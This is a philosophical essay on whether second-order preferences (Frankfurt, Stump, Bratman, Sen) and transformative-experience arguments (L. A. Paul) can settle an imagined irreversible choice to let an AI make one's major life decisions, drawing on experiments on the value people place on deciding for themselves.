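# Wanting to Govern Oneself or Wanting to Defer to AI: Whether Second-Order Preferences Can Settle the Choice

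## The choice to hand decisions to AI, and why its results may be impossible to judge beforehand

A second-order preference, broadly, is a preference about how one's own will is formed or whose judgment guides it. Wanting to keep running one's own life and wanting to follow someone wiser are both examples. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to want less money. Philosophers have long argued over how much weight these preferences deserve. The question now matters in practice because people can hand AI systems decisions they once had to make themselves, and may one day be able to hand over nearly all of them.

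Mara and Joel are two imaginary people who receive the same offer. For the rest of their lives, an AI would make all their major decisions about work, money, medical care and where to live, and they could never withdraw. The AI is honest, and it has a better record than either of them on questions with checkable answers, such as which savings plan costs less or which operation has fewer complications. Mara wants to remain someone who runs her own life. Joel has thought about the offer for a long time and wants better judgment than his own to guide him. Both have to imagine what living this way would be like, because neither has experienced it.

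### From advice to ceding control

Most of the ways people already rely on AI fall well short of what Mara and Joel face. If Mara asks an AI which pension fund to choose, weighs the answer and then picks one, she has taken advice. If she tells it to move a fixed sum into the cheapest fund by Friday, she has delegated a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as an allocation of tasks that also transfers authority and responsibility, with clearly specified roles and boundaries. Mara still sets the boundary here. She would go further if she deferred to the AI across a whole domain, acting on its judgment instead of her own in all money matters. She could still stop next month, an option she would lose if she ceded control irrevocably.

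Personal AI agents already handle a good deal of delegated work. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user opens to them. They also take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments that fit a user's budget or starting a refund request once the user approves it, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A user who must approve the refund has delegated a job and can take it back.

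Some people go beyond delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked for permission over spending, dating and careers, in exchanges that sometimes ran past two hundred turns. They accepted the AI's verdicts with replies such as "I'll do it" and often adopted its standards. That looks like deference, although any of them could have stopped at any time. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) contains a scenario much closer to Mara and Joel's offer, in which people give up their autonomy to a vastly more intelligent AI in exchange for relief from the fatigue of deciding what to eat, whom to date and how to vote.

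People can also slide from advice into deference without choosing to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows a distinction that fits such cases from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, between *opting*, or confronting a life-changing and often irreversible choice as one's own, and *drifting* into a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji worries that AI can make drifting look like opting. Mara and Joel avoid this problem because they get a single offer with clear terms. A real handover would probably involve much more drift, so their case is better suited to testing a principle than to predicting what most people will do.

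### The ordinary calculation

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to compare expected values. For an action *A* with possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on,

$$EV(A) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid A) \times V(o_i)$$

Here *P* is the probability of an outcome if the person does *A*, and *V* is how good that outcome would be for them. The person works out the sum for each option and chooses the one with the highest total. In a betting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected value of $2.50, so the bet is better than staying out, which has an expected value of zero. Rough figures are enough for everyday decisions.

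Mara could try the same thing. She would list the ways life under the AI might go (healthier but bored, say, or richer and content), guess the chance of each, rate each one, and compare the total with the total for a life in which she makes her own decisions. The chances are hard to guess, but the philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the method fails at the ratings.

### The vampire's offer

Paul's best-known illustration is an offer to become a vampire. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula arrives at midnight and demands a final answer within moments. The chooser has already toured castles in Romania, talked with Dracula's followers and texted an old friend who has become a vampire. They all recommend it, but none of them can explain why in terms a human could use because, as the friend says, only a vampire can understand the value of being one. The chooser knows as much as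 any human can and still doesn't know what life as a vampire would be like.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when a person has to undergo it to find out what it is like. The standard comparison is the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physics of color, but learns something new when she first sees red. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) applied the idea to having a first child, arguing that a would-be parent cannot rationally assign any value to the outcome. If she writes down a number and it turns out to be right, she was lucky. Paul (2014) made the same point about breakfast in an earlier talk, *The Transformative Experience*. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people adore and others find revolting, cannot choose between durian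 and pineapple on taste, because the value of tasting durian "is not defined" for that person.

A more cautious rule doesn't help. People who don't know the probabilities sometimes use *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. But Paul points out that maximin also requires rating the outcomes. Mara can't use it to show that turning the AI down is the safe choice unless she can already rate the worst life she might have under the AI.

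Besides the problem of missing information, some experiences are also *personally transformative*, meaning that they change what a person fundamentally cares about. A transformative choice is one whose result may both supply the missing information and change the person in this way. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes a passage from Paul's 2014 book about a neighbor, once a vegetarian who liked hot yoga, who became a vampire against her will and now loves it. Her enthusiasm may be sincere, but she has it because she was bitten.

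Paul's 2014 talk contains a more domestic version, in which a person values a life without children but all the research shows that parenthood would change her preferences and make her far happier by her new standards. She can follow the research and trade her present self for a different one, or follow her present preferences and turn down a life she would have come to treasure. More data about either set of preferences would not settle which set she should use to decide, which is why Paul thinks being rational can require a kind of self-alienation.

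### What Mara and Joel cannot know

The AI offer raises both problems. Neither Mara nor Joel has lived an adult life in which someone else permanently settled every large question. Mara pictures a sort of early retirement from being herself, while Joel pictures relief. On Paul's view, neither picture is evidence of what that life would be like. They know fairly well what it is like to decide for themselves, but to compare the two lives they would also need to know what it is like to defer.

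Their values may shift as well. After ten years without making a major decision, Mara might stop caring about deciding and find her old self rather comical. Joel might miss deciding and have no way to start again. Or he might be entirely content, but his contentment would be weaker evidence that he had chosen well than he supposed, because the AI would have picked the job and the town, and indirectly many of the people, that shaped his tastes. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) reports a smaller version of this worry from research on film recommendations. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what a viewer likes or by showing similar films until the viewer comes to like them. Paul has the same suspicion about vampires, since Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires.

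Villiger thinks it would not help Mara and Joel to ask the AI which life they would prefer, even if the AI had no biases and drew correct conclusions from whatever data exist. AI is useful when the relevant facts can be found. It can list the restaurants within a ten-minute walk or look up the risk of an allergic reaction to shellfish (about 3 percent). But for a transformative choice, no data exist that would predict the value of the outcome to this particular person. Ji adds that a score or a probability can do harm in such cases because it makes an unknown future look like an ordinary risk.

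### How deep the ignorance goes

Many philosophers think Paul has overstated the problem. Dougherty and colleagues separate knowing what an experience is like from estimating how good it is. Their main example is a Mystery Closet at a funfair. Entry is free, almost nobody has had the experience before, and every one of several thousand customers has reported valuing it greatly. A newcomer has excellent reason to go in despite having no idea what happens inside. Likewise, people who have never suffered extreme torture can still see that they should not accept it for a couple of dollars. Besides testimony, Dougherty and colleagues say people can estimate an experience's value from how others behave and from similar experiences of their own. Someone who has hated every intensely salty food so far can expect to dislike Vegemite.

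Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations about a new experience are enough for a rational decision. A couple with no children can foresee lost sleep and tighter money, and they probably know what both are like. Villiger (2024) surveys the debate in *Transformative Experience* and cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people forecast their emotions about transformative outcomes no worse than their emotions about familiar ones. Much of what matters in a large decision, such as health, income and duties to other people, also doesn't depend on how the outcome feels.

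Paul replies that the unknown part may outweigh the known part. Life as a parent, or as a vampire, might feel so wonderful or so dreadful that the facts about money hardly matter. But the mere possibility of this, which could go in either direction, seems a poor reason to ignore the facts one has.

Some evaluation is possible for Mara and Joel. Suppose good studies showed that people who follow the AI's medical decisions live several years longer. Both would have a real reason to accept, and Mara would have to admit it. Suppose instead that Mara looks after an ailing father and the AI could move her to another city. She would have a reason to refuse, and she could see it without imagining her future feelings. In extreme cases, the life a person already knows may be bad enough to decide the matter alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the philosopher McKinnon's argument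 that for many trans people with severe depression, not transitioning is bad enough to make transition a rational choice, even if they don't know exactly what it will be like. Joel could reason the same way if he were wrecking his life badly enough.

Still, the reply helps them less than it helps a would-be parent. Parents are everywhere and talk about parenthood constantly, but nobody has spent decades under an AI that made every major decision and allowed no exit. Childhood, military service and a long hospital stay resemble it in some respects, but they normally end. Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or messy evidence makes estimates difficult. They also accept that a change in preferences poses a problem, since standard decision theory works from current preferences and doesn't specify how much weight future ones deserve. But they deny that the novelty of an experience adds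 any further difficulty. They may well be right about that, but Mara would still have to decide whether the approval of her later, altered self should count.

Comparing outcomes can therefore rule out some versions of the offer and recommend others, but it may not settle the choice. The known facts might be evenly balanced, or they might favor acceptance only by standards that acceptance would create. For such cases, Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovering who one will become. *Choosing to be changed* starts instead from who one already is. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her a reason to go that doesn't depend on predicting her experience.

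Mara and Joel might reason similarly, except that each values a way of making decisions. Mara can want to run her own life, and Joel can want better judgment to guide his, even if neither knows how things would turn out. Can a preference about how one's life is governed settle the choice when they can't compare the outcomes?

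## Frankfurt's account of wanting to want something

Most of the vocabulary for describing preferences like Mara's and Joel's comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt wanted to know what sets persons apart from other creatures, and he thought it was that persons care which of their wants they act on. He doubted that the difference was intelligence, since some animals seem to deliberate before they act, and a creature could be very good at getting what it wanted without caring which want it acted on.

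### Desires, the will and volitions

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as Mara's desire to spend her savings on a trip to Peru. As Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, she can have this desire and also want to stay at home, and she may be unaware that she wants to go or even believe that she doesn't. Frankfurt reserves the word *will* for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. Mara's desire to travel is her will if it moves her to buy the ticket, but not if another desire leads her to keep the money in the bank.

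Mara might also have a *second-order desire* about her wish to travel, such as wanting to care less about it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to end up taking the drug. An alcoholic who wants to act on her wish to stay sober rather than her wish to drink has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*, because she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her.

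On Frankfurt's account, having second-order volitions makes someone a person, and a creature without them is a *wanton*. According to course notes on the paper from Pomona College, Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals as wantons, along with young children and some adults. A wanton can reason and have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which desire it acts on. This use of "person" is a bit stipulative, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, since most people would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. That seems fair, but the distinction is useful whatever terms one uses.

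### The three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the contrast with three people who have the same drug addiction. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but takes the drug anyway. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. When he acts on the craving instead, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is in his own mind. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do whatever he could to restore the craving if it faded.

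People have freedom of action when they can do what they want to do. Frankfurt models freedom of the will on this: a person has it when they can have the will they want to have. Eleonore Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, breaks this into three conditions:

1. The person has second-order volitions.
2. The person's will does not conflict with them.
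3. The person has this will because of them, so that different second-order volitions would have produced a different will.

The wanton addict fails the first condition and the unwilling addict fails the second. The willing addict meets both but fails the third. He would take the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it, so he has the will he wants only by luck.

Frankfurt nevertheless holds the willing addict responsible for taking the drug. The addict acts freely because he acts on a desire he wants to act on, even though he lacks freedom of the will. The unwilling addict neither acts freely nor has freedom of the will.

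The third condition seems to have weakened over time. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a free will as "volitional unanimity", meaning that the desire governing a person's action agrees with their higher-order volition about which desire should govern it. He adds that blind chance could conceivably produce this agreement. By that test, the willing addict would seem to have a free will after all.

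Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, had already noticed a wider shift in Frankfurt's articles. The early ones are about when people are responsible for what they do, while the later ones focus more on an ideal of psychic health. Mara and Joel's problem is closer to the later work, because they want to know which of their wishes are really theirs and how much depends on the answer, and nobody is trying to decide whether to blame them.

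### Why the higher desire should count

Suppose Joel wants to follow the AI's judgment, and wants this desire to win out over his habit of arguing with advisers. Frankfurt's account treats the second desire as showing what Joel himself wants. But it is just another of Joel's desires, and he might wish he weren't someone who longed for guidance. The regress objection is that he would then seem to need a third-order desire to settle whether the second-order one is his own, a fourth to settle the status of the third, and so on. If every desire needs a higher one behind it, no desire is ever finally the person's own. Frankfurt could reply that some desires don't need this backing, but he would then have to explain why first-order desires do.

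In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson raised a related objection that would remain even if the series stopped at the second level. He asked what gives second-order volitions any special relation to the person. The fact that a desire is about another desire seems to be no reason to treat it as the person's real view. People can even be wantons about their second-order desires, with several in conflict and no preference about which should win.

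Watson looked for the missing authority in a person's values, or what they judge worth doing. On this view, the unwilling addict's craving does not represent him because it conflicts with his judgment about how to live. Stump agrees that the account must include judgment, but she thinks Watson was wrong to count only the ends a person has when reasoning well, since people also endorse things for bad reasons. She reports that Watson later became dissatisfied with his view for the same reason.

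Other philosophers doubt that rejecting a desire makes it foreign to the person who has it. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire for drink to stop moving her. That desire may still be a central part of who she is, and she might be fooling herself if she disowned it. Their alternative account gives most weight to how stable an attitude is over time. Scanlon describes a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them unprompted, so he makes himself stop and consider them before agreeing to any plan. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish it weren't necessary, because his inattention is a fact about him even though he rejects it.

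These examples count strongly against treating endorsed desires as the whole of a person, but less strongly against the narrower claim that endorsing a desire changes a person's relation to it. Sayre-McCord and Smith themselves allow that Frankfurt's hierarchy may capture what a person *willingly* owns, which is the sense that matters most to someone deciding how to live.

### Decisive commitment and the checked sum

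Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that a person can commit decisively to a first-order desire and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises about them. Watson replied that merely forbidding the next question is arbitrary. According to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016), Frankfurt later conceded that his first explanation had been obscure, but denied that stopping the regress had to be arbitrary.

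His defense, in "Identification and Wholeheartedness", compares a person reflecting on their desires to someone checking a sum. They could check again, but if the results agree and they have no reason to expect a different one, they can sensibly stop. In the same way, a person who finds no conflict among their desires, and expects none from further reflection, can decide that a desire is theirs. Frankfurt thinks the decision itself makes the desire fully the person's own.

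Frankfurt gives the example of someone who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but also notices a spiteful wish to hurt him. Once the person sides with the first desire, the spite may remain, but it now conflicts with the person rather than just with the other desire. Frankfurt calls someone who takes a side without reservation *wholehearted*, even if they still feel tempted.

The comparison with arithmetic shows that a person can stop reflecting for a reason, but it is less clear that this is enough for Frankfurt's account. Someone stops checking a sum because they think the answer is correct, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on what they decide. In Frankfurt's case, the decision is supposed to *make* the desire the person's own, so there is no independent answer to check.

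The philosopher David Velleman objected that separating oneself from an unwanted desire, as Frankfurt seemed to advise, might do more harm than the conflict it was meant to resolve. His example was Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the patient became ill through the effort to separate himself from his hatred. Frankfurt answered that identification, unlike repression, does not hide a desire from consciousness. Frankfurt seems to be right. A man who admits that he envies his friend and resolves not to act on it has not hidden the envy from himself, though he could still underestimate how large a part of him it is.

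### Satisfaction

The decision account had a further problem, because a decision is something a person does, and one can ask whether they identify with it. By the time of "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt accepted that he hadn't escaped the regress. His new answer was that identification depends on *satisfaction*, which is the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. A satisfied person doesn't need to approve of their desires or adopt any further attitude toward them, so there is nothing for a higher attitude to endorse, and the regress doesn't begin.

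A person can also stand behind a desire without enthusiasm. Frankfurt says that people may accept their motives in weary resignation, and another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that someone can identify with a desire they think trivial or don't approve of. Endorsing a desire in this sense means accepting it as one's own, even if one thinks it a poor thing to want.

The drawback is that satisfaction looks rather like indifference. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, argues that Frankfurt's free person is very close to his wanton, and that one also needs to know how the person came to be satisfied. Peeters adds Velleman's point that depression might explain a lack of resistance. If Joel stopped objecting to being told what to do because he was too tired to object to anything, he might pass the test without endorsing anything.

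Frankfurt tried to rule out such cases by saying that the absence of resistance must not be "wantonly unselfconscious" but must reflect some understanding of one's own state. Peeters finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that satisfaction does not require the person to do anything. The requirement is sensible, but it brings back some of the reflection Frankfurt had hoped to avoid.

### Caring and what one cannot will

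Frankfurt's work on caring gives a fuller picture because caring involves doing something. In the 2005 lectures he imagines someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb and is willing to act on the desire, but wouldn't mind if it vanished. Someone who cares about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it. They feel that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and will try to revive it if it starts to fade. Caring therefore keeps a person's will unified over time, and not just at a given moment as agreement between desires does.

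If Mara merely enjoyed making decisions, she could stop enjoying it without regret, as people lose a taste for sweets. But if she *cares* about running her own life, she also wants to keep caring about it. Someone who told her that she would no longer mind after ten years under the AI would then be describing part of what she wants to avoid.

Sometimes a person cares about something so deeply that they can't will otherwise, which Frankfurt calls *volitional necessity*. They may have the power and skill to do a thing, and may even conclude that they ought to do it, yet be unable to bring themselves to do it. Mara might decide, after a bad year, that the sensible thing is to accept the AI's offer, then sit down with the contract and find that she cannot sign. If volitional necessity explains this, she is stopped by her own will rather than by anything outside her, and she wouldn't want to have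 a different will.

Frankfurt thinks addiction is fundamentally different from wholehearted love, although neither the addict nor the lover can do otherwise. Addiction forces a person to submit unwillingly, whereas people who love wholeheartedly cannot help caring and cannot help fully endorsing the fact that they care. They may love a person, an ideal or a way of living. Frankfurt specifies "wholehearted" because real people are usually more ambivalent, and he admits to leaving ambivalence out to keep the discussion simple. The willing addict is a problem for his distinction, since he too is glad to have a desire he can't get rid of.

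Volitional necessity deals with the regress because the next question is no longer open. Mara can say the words "should I want to care about this?", but she has no standpoint from which she could seriously answer no. Unlike the exhausted Joel, she isn't passive.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* groups Frankfurt's view with others that find autonomy in the harmony of a person's attitudes. On strict versions, people moved by an irresistible desire can still be autonomous if they don't object to it. Rival views require that people be able to change their minds when they find good reason to. Philosophers who hold rival views would see Mara's inability to sign as integrity if she could still respond to a good argument, and otherwise as a kind of captivity.

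Appealing to volitional necessity also poses a practical difficulty. Frankfurt warns that people are often wrong about what they care about and don't know what they can bring themselves to do until the moment comes. Mara might say that she could never sign and then do so easily.

### Stump's appeal to reasoning

Stump asks where second-order desires come from. She borrows from Thomas Aquinas the idea that people will something only when their intellect presents it as good under some description. In her revision of Frankfurt's account, a second-order volition results from reasoning about one's first-order desires. The reasoning can be unconscious, hasty or bad, but it has to be the person's own.

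This gives Stump an answer to the regress. Suppose a woman concludes that exercise is good for her, and so wants her desire to exercise to prevail over her desire to stay in bed. If she asks whether she should want *that*, she has to reconsider whether exercise is good for her. Her third-order volition only confirms or rejects the reasoning she has already done. Stump argues that in most cases the third order collapses into the second in this way.

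Stump allows an exception for desires that persist after a change of mind. A man brought up as a Southern Baptist gives up his religion and joins a sailing club, where the members drink beer after races. He now sees no harm in drinking, but he feels guilty and still has his childhood desire not to want to drink. He therefore forms a third-order desire to lose that second-order desire. If he later returned to his old faith, he wouldn't need a fourth-order desire. He would reconsider drinking, change his mind, and stop fighting his second-order desire. Stump concludes that the hierarchy has two or three levels.

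Her argument assumes that wanting a desire is good only if the thing desired is good. Frankfurt's doctor is a counterexample if the assumption covers every second-order desire, because the doctor has a good reason to want the craving and none to take the drug. The assumption works much better for second-order volitions, because someone who wants a desire to determine what they do will normally think well of the action it leads to.

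Mara's preference fits the pattern, except that her reasoning is about a way of making decisions. She may want her own judgment to guide her even when she suspects it will lead her to the worse pension. But if she asks whether she should want to be that sort of person, she will return to her reasons for valuing self-government. Those reasons must still persuade her when she reconsiders them, but she doesn't need an endless series of wants.

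Stump's revision also offers a reply to Watson. Second-order desires count because they express the person's reasoning, rather than because of their rank in the hierarchy, and Stump thinks nobody could lose the ability to reason and remain a person. But the reply gives up much of what was distinctive in Frankfurt's account, which located the person in the will, by locating the person in the intellect as well.

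### Bratman's policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman keeps the hierarchy but changes its top level. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his view, a desire is a person's own when they have an intention or policy of treating it as a reason when deliberating. Such policies are often called *self-governing policies*. Suppose Mara notices that she is drawn to jobs that would impress her brother. She might adopt a policy of giving this no weight and a good deal of weight to whether the work interests her. She would still feel drawn to jobs that would impress him, but she would no longer count that in a job's favor.

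Such a policy has authority because it links the job Mara takes at thirty with the one she turns down at fifty, and lets her make plans she can expect to keep. A passing wish doesn't organize a life this way, even if it is a wish about another wish. Bratman can therefore answer Watson without appealing to a desire's rank or claiming that each policy follows from a judgment about what is best. Scanlon makes the related point that someone may have good enough reasons for several careers and simply choose one, and that the choice then gives them new reasons.

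Sayre-McCord and Smith think this leaves Bratman with a dilemma. If Mara can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one, it is hard to see why going along with a pretense should make the desire especially hers. If she can't, the policy seems to contain the judgment of value that Watson asked for. The first half may be too quick, since a person can follow a policy without having any view on whether it treats the right things as reasons. But it would be strange to govern one's life by a policy that one would keep even after discovering that its reasons are bad.

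Mara's and Joel's preferences look more like policies than cravings. Each is a settled view about what should count in decisions and could shape decades of choices.

### What endorsement leaves open

All of these accounts concern when a will is a person's own, and they put few limits on what the person may endorse. Frankfurt calls the unity of a free will "purely structural" and says it implies nothing about what the person desires. Stump allows the reasoning behind a second-order volition to be full of mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about harmony accounts in general, which don't require a person's higher attitudes to be rational, well-informed or even of their own making. If a man wholeheartedly wanted to give his pension to a swindler, the decision would be his own, even though he would lose the pension.

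This was partly because of what Frankfurt set out to do. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who fault him for lacking normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive toward what they care about. An account can achieve that aim without being a good source of advice.

Frankfurt did eventually argue from what people care about to what they should do. In the lectures, he says that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so judging what is important already requires a standard of importance. He concludes that this standard can come only from what a person actually cares about, and that wholehearted love is the only legitimate authority on the matter. He allows some criticism even of people's deepest ends. He calls people irrational if they would destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger, or if they love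 death or disability for its own sake. But he accepts that two people can care about opposed things without either being mistaken.

If Frankfurt is right, a wholehearted preference could guide Mara or Joel directly, and they could legitimately reach different answers. But his argument can be challenged. He stops the regress at a basic fact about what someone cares about. A philosopher who thinks some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them could just as well stop it at the basic importance of something like relieving suffering.

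Frankfurt's view also wouldn't give Mara and Joel an easy answer. He says that love can go wrong when people misunderstand what they love or what it will demand, and that they should be clear about what they are getting into. Mara and Joel can meet this condition only in part, because they can't imagine the results of the offer. Joel may be wholehearted about wanting better judgment to guide him and still have a poor idea of what being guided for life involves. His preference couldn't settle the choice without a further argument for why being guided is worth wanting, and Mara would need the same kind of argument for running her own life.

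## What these preferences are for, and how strongly people hold them

Wanting to govern your own life may not be a second-order desire by Frankfurt's definition, although it sounds like one. Mara's wish to pick her own pension is about who picks it, not about any of her desires. A three-year-old who insists on buttoning his own coat has the same kind of wish, and it is no evidence that he cares which of his desires moves him.

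But Mara might mean something closer to Frankfurt's idea. If she wants her actions to come from her own weighing of reasons, her wish is about how a desire comes to move her. Her sentence could express either wish, or at least two others.

### Four objects of preference

A preference about how one's life is governed can be about any of four things, and Mara and Joel could have a version of each.

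| What the preference is about | Mara's version | Joel's version |
|---|---|---|
| Which desires move me | She wants concern for her father to move her, rather than fear of her boss | He wants his wish to follow good advice to beat his urge to argue |
| Who makes the decision | She wants to pick the pension herself | He wants the AI to pick it |
| What kind of person I am | She wants to be someone who runs her own life | He wants to be someone humble enough to take guidance |
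| Which ranking of outcomes I have | She wants to care more about free time than about salary | He wants to care more about his health than about excitement |

People can get one of these without the others. Mara could make every decision herself but act out of fear of her boss each time. She would then have control but not the will she wanted. Joel could let the AI run everything and still long for excitement.

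The AI's offer directly changes only who makes the decisions, and its effect on character varies from person to person. Mara cannot be someone who runs her own life unless she makes at least some of the large decisions, so her wish for control and her wish to be a certain kind of person are satisfied or frustrated together. Joel could get one of his wishes without the other, because a contract that stops him from overruling the AI would give him guidance but might leave him as stubborn as ever.

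### Rankings of rankings

Economists usually describe a person by a single ranking of outcomes. In the 1970s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen asked what happens if people can also rank different rankings of outcomes.

In Jeffrey's theory of decision, people have preferences among propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. "I smoke" is a proposition, but so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining", and a person can therefore want the second one to be false. Jeffrey's example in "Preference among Preferences" (1974) is a smoker who prefers smoking (*S*) to abstaining (*A*) and wishes he had the opposite preference. If the sign ≻ means that he prefers what stands on its left, then

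$$S \succ A \quad \text{and} \quad (A \succ S) \succ (S \succ A)$$

The smoker isn't contradicting himself, because the first preference is about cigarettes and the second is about preferences.

Sen was more interested in morality. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he complained that economists used one ranking to represent a person's interests, idea of what should be done, and actual choices, although these can all differ. He proposed a *meta-ranking*, a ranking of the possible rankings of a set of actions.

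Suppose Joel receives a bonus and can bet it, spend it on a holiday or pay off his debts. Leaving out ties, he could put the three options in six different orders. Here are three of them, starting with the one he would most like to have:

1. Debts, then holiday, then bet
2. Holiday, then debts, then bet
3. Bet, then holiday, then debts

The third is his actual ranking. Sen stressed that a meta-ranking does more than identify the best ranking. Joel may never come to like paying his debts most, but he can see from the list that preferring a holiday to a bet would be progress.

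Suppose the AI takes over and pays the debts. Joel gets the option that comes first in the ranking he wishes he had, but he still has the third ranking and may regret not betting on the horse. The AI could instead leave the money with him and persuade him to adopt the first ranking, so that he paid the debts gladly. He would then have the preferences he wanted and would have made the decision himself. So a preference for different preferences is not by itself a reason to let someone else decide, and a person who is content with her ranking could still want to act on it herself.

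The ranking could include control if the options said who acts, as in "I pay my debts" and "the AI pays my debts". A preference between these is an ordinary first-order preference. But in real decisions the two would usually differ in other ways, such as how soon the debts get paid, so it would be hard to know which difference the person cared about.

### Holding the results equal

The way to find out is to make everything else the same and see whether the person still minds who decides. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, set this out in a simple model. Let *U* be the value to someone of what they end up with, *d* the value they put on having decided it themselves, and *p* the price of deciding:

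$$\text{Deciding oneself: } U + d - p \qquad\qquad \text{Delegating: } U$$

If all the options are equally good for the person, *U* is the same on both sides and cancels out, so they will pay to decide only if *d* is greater than *p*. A positive *d* is a non-instrumental preference for deciding, and a negative one means the person would pay to have the decision made for them. People who care only about results have a *d* of zero.

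Suppose the AI would choose the same job, pension and surgeon for Mara as she would choose for herself. If she would still rather do the choosing, and would give up £200 a year to do it, at least part of her wish is non-instrumental. If she no longer minded, she had wanted to decide because she expected to decide better, and a good enough AI would answer her objection. Someone who says "Nobody knows me as well as I do" is likewise predicting better results, though it sounds like a wish for independence.

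Joel's wish is more likely to fail the test. The obvious reason for wanting better judgment to guide him is that it leads to better decisions. If that is his only reason, his wish disappears when the results are equal, and he shouldn't care who decides. That wouldn't make it a worse wish, since most people let a pilot fly the plane for the same reason. But it would then depend entirely on a forecast of how his life would go under the AI, and he has trouble making that forecast.

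Joel might still want to defer to the AI even if its choices turned out no better than his own. He may find decisions exhausting, or dread being to blame for a bad one. Or he may want his life to rest on sound thinking, even where his own sloppy thinking would have led him to the same pension. Anyone willing to take over could satisfy a wish to be rid of decisions, but only the second motive is a wish for better judgment.

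One weakness of the test is that its answer depends on what counts as a result. If Mara's satisfaction at having chosen counts, making the results equal removes that satisfaction too, and hardly anyone could pass. It seems better to equalize the job, the money and the health, but not the feelings that come from having made the decision. Some cases still fall in between. The twenty evenings Joel would spend comparing pension plans are part of deciding, but the loss of that time could also count as a result.

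### What people pay to decide

Economists and psychologists have run versions of this test with real money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied pairs of people. One member of each pair had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, with money at stake for both, and could hand this right to the other. The experimenters first found the terms on which each holder was just willing to give up the right. On those terms, keeping it and giving it up each amounted to a gamble with known payoffs. Participants later valued the same gambles with no decision right attached. A large majority had been willing to give up the right only for a gamble they valued more than the one they had by keeping it, and the difference is how much they valued the right itself. Since each decision also affected a partner's earnings, some of that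 value may have come from enjoying power over another person.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed this complication. Participants looked briefly at questions from a quiz they would take and a quiz an anonymous partner would take, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a certain question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Given these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices. Participants did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

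An earlier version of the study, *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), found that its 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, were sensitive to the price of control. When the two chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, although their estimates justified doing so only 53.8 percent of the time. When the gap was more than twenty points, they almost always took the better bet, whoever it depended on. The most common premium was zero, and a few people would pay to avoid relying on themselves. If Mara were like the typical participant, she would insist on deciding when she and the AI were about equally good, and defer when the AI was clearly better.

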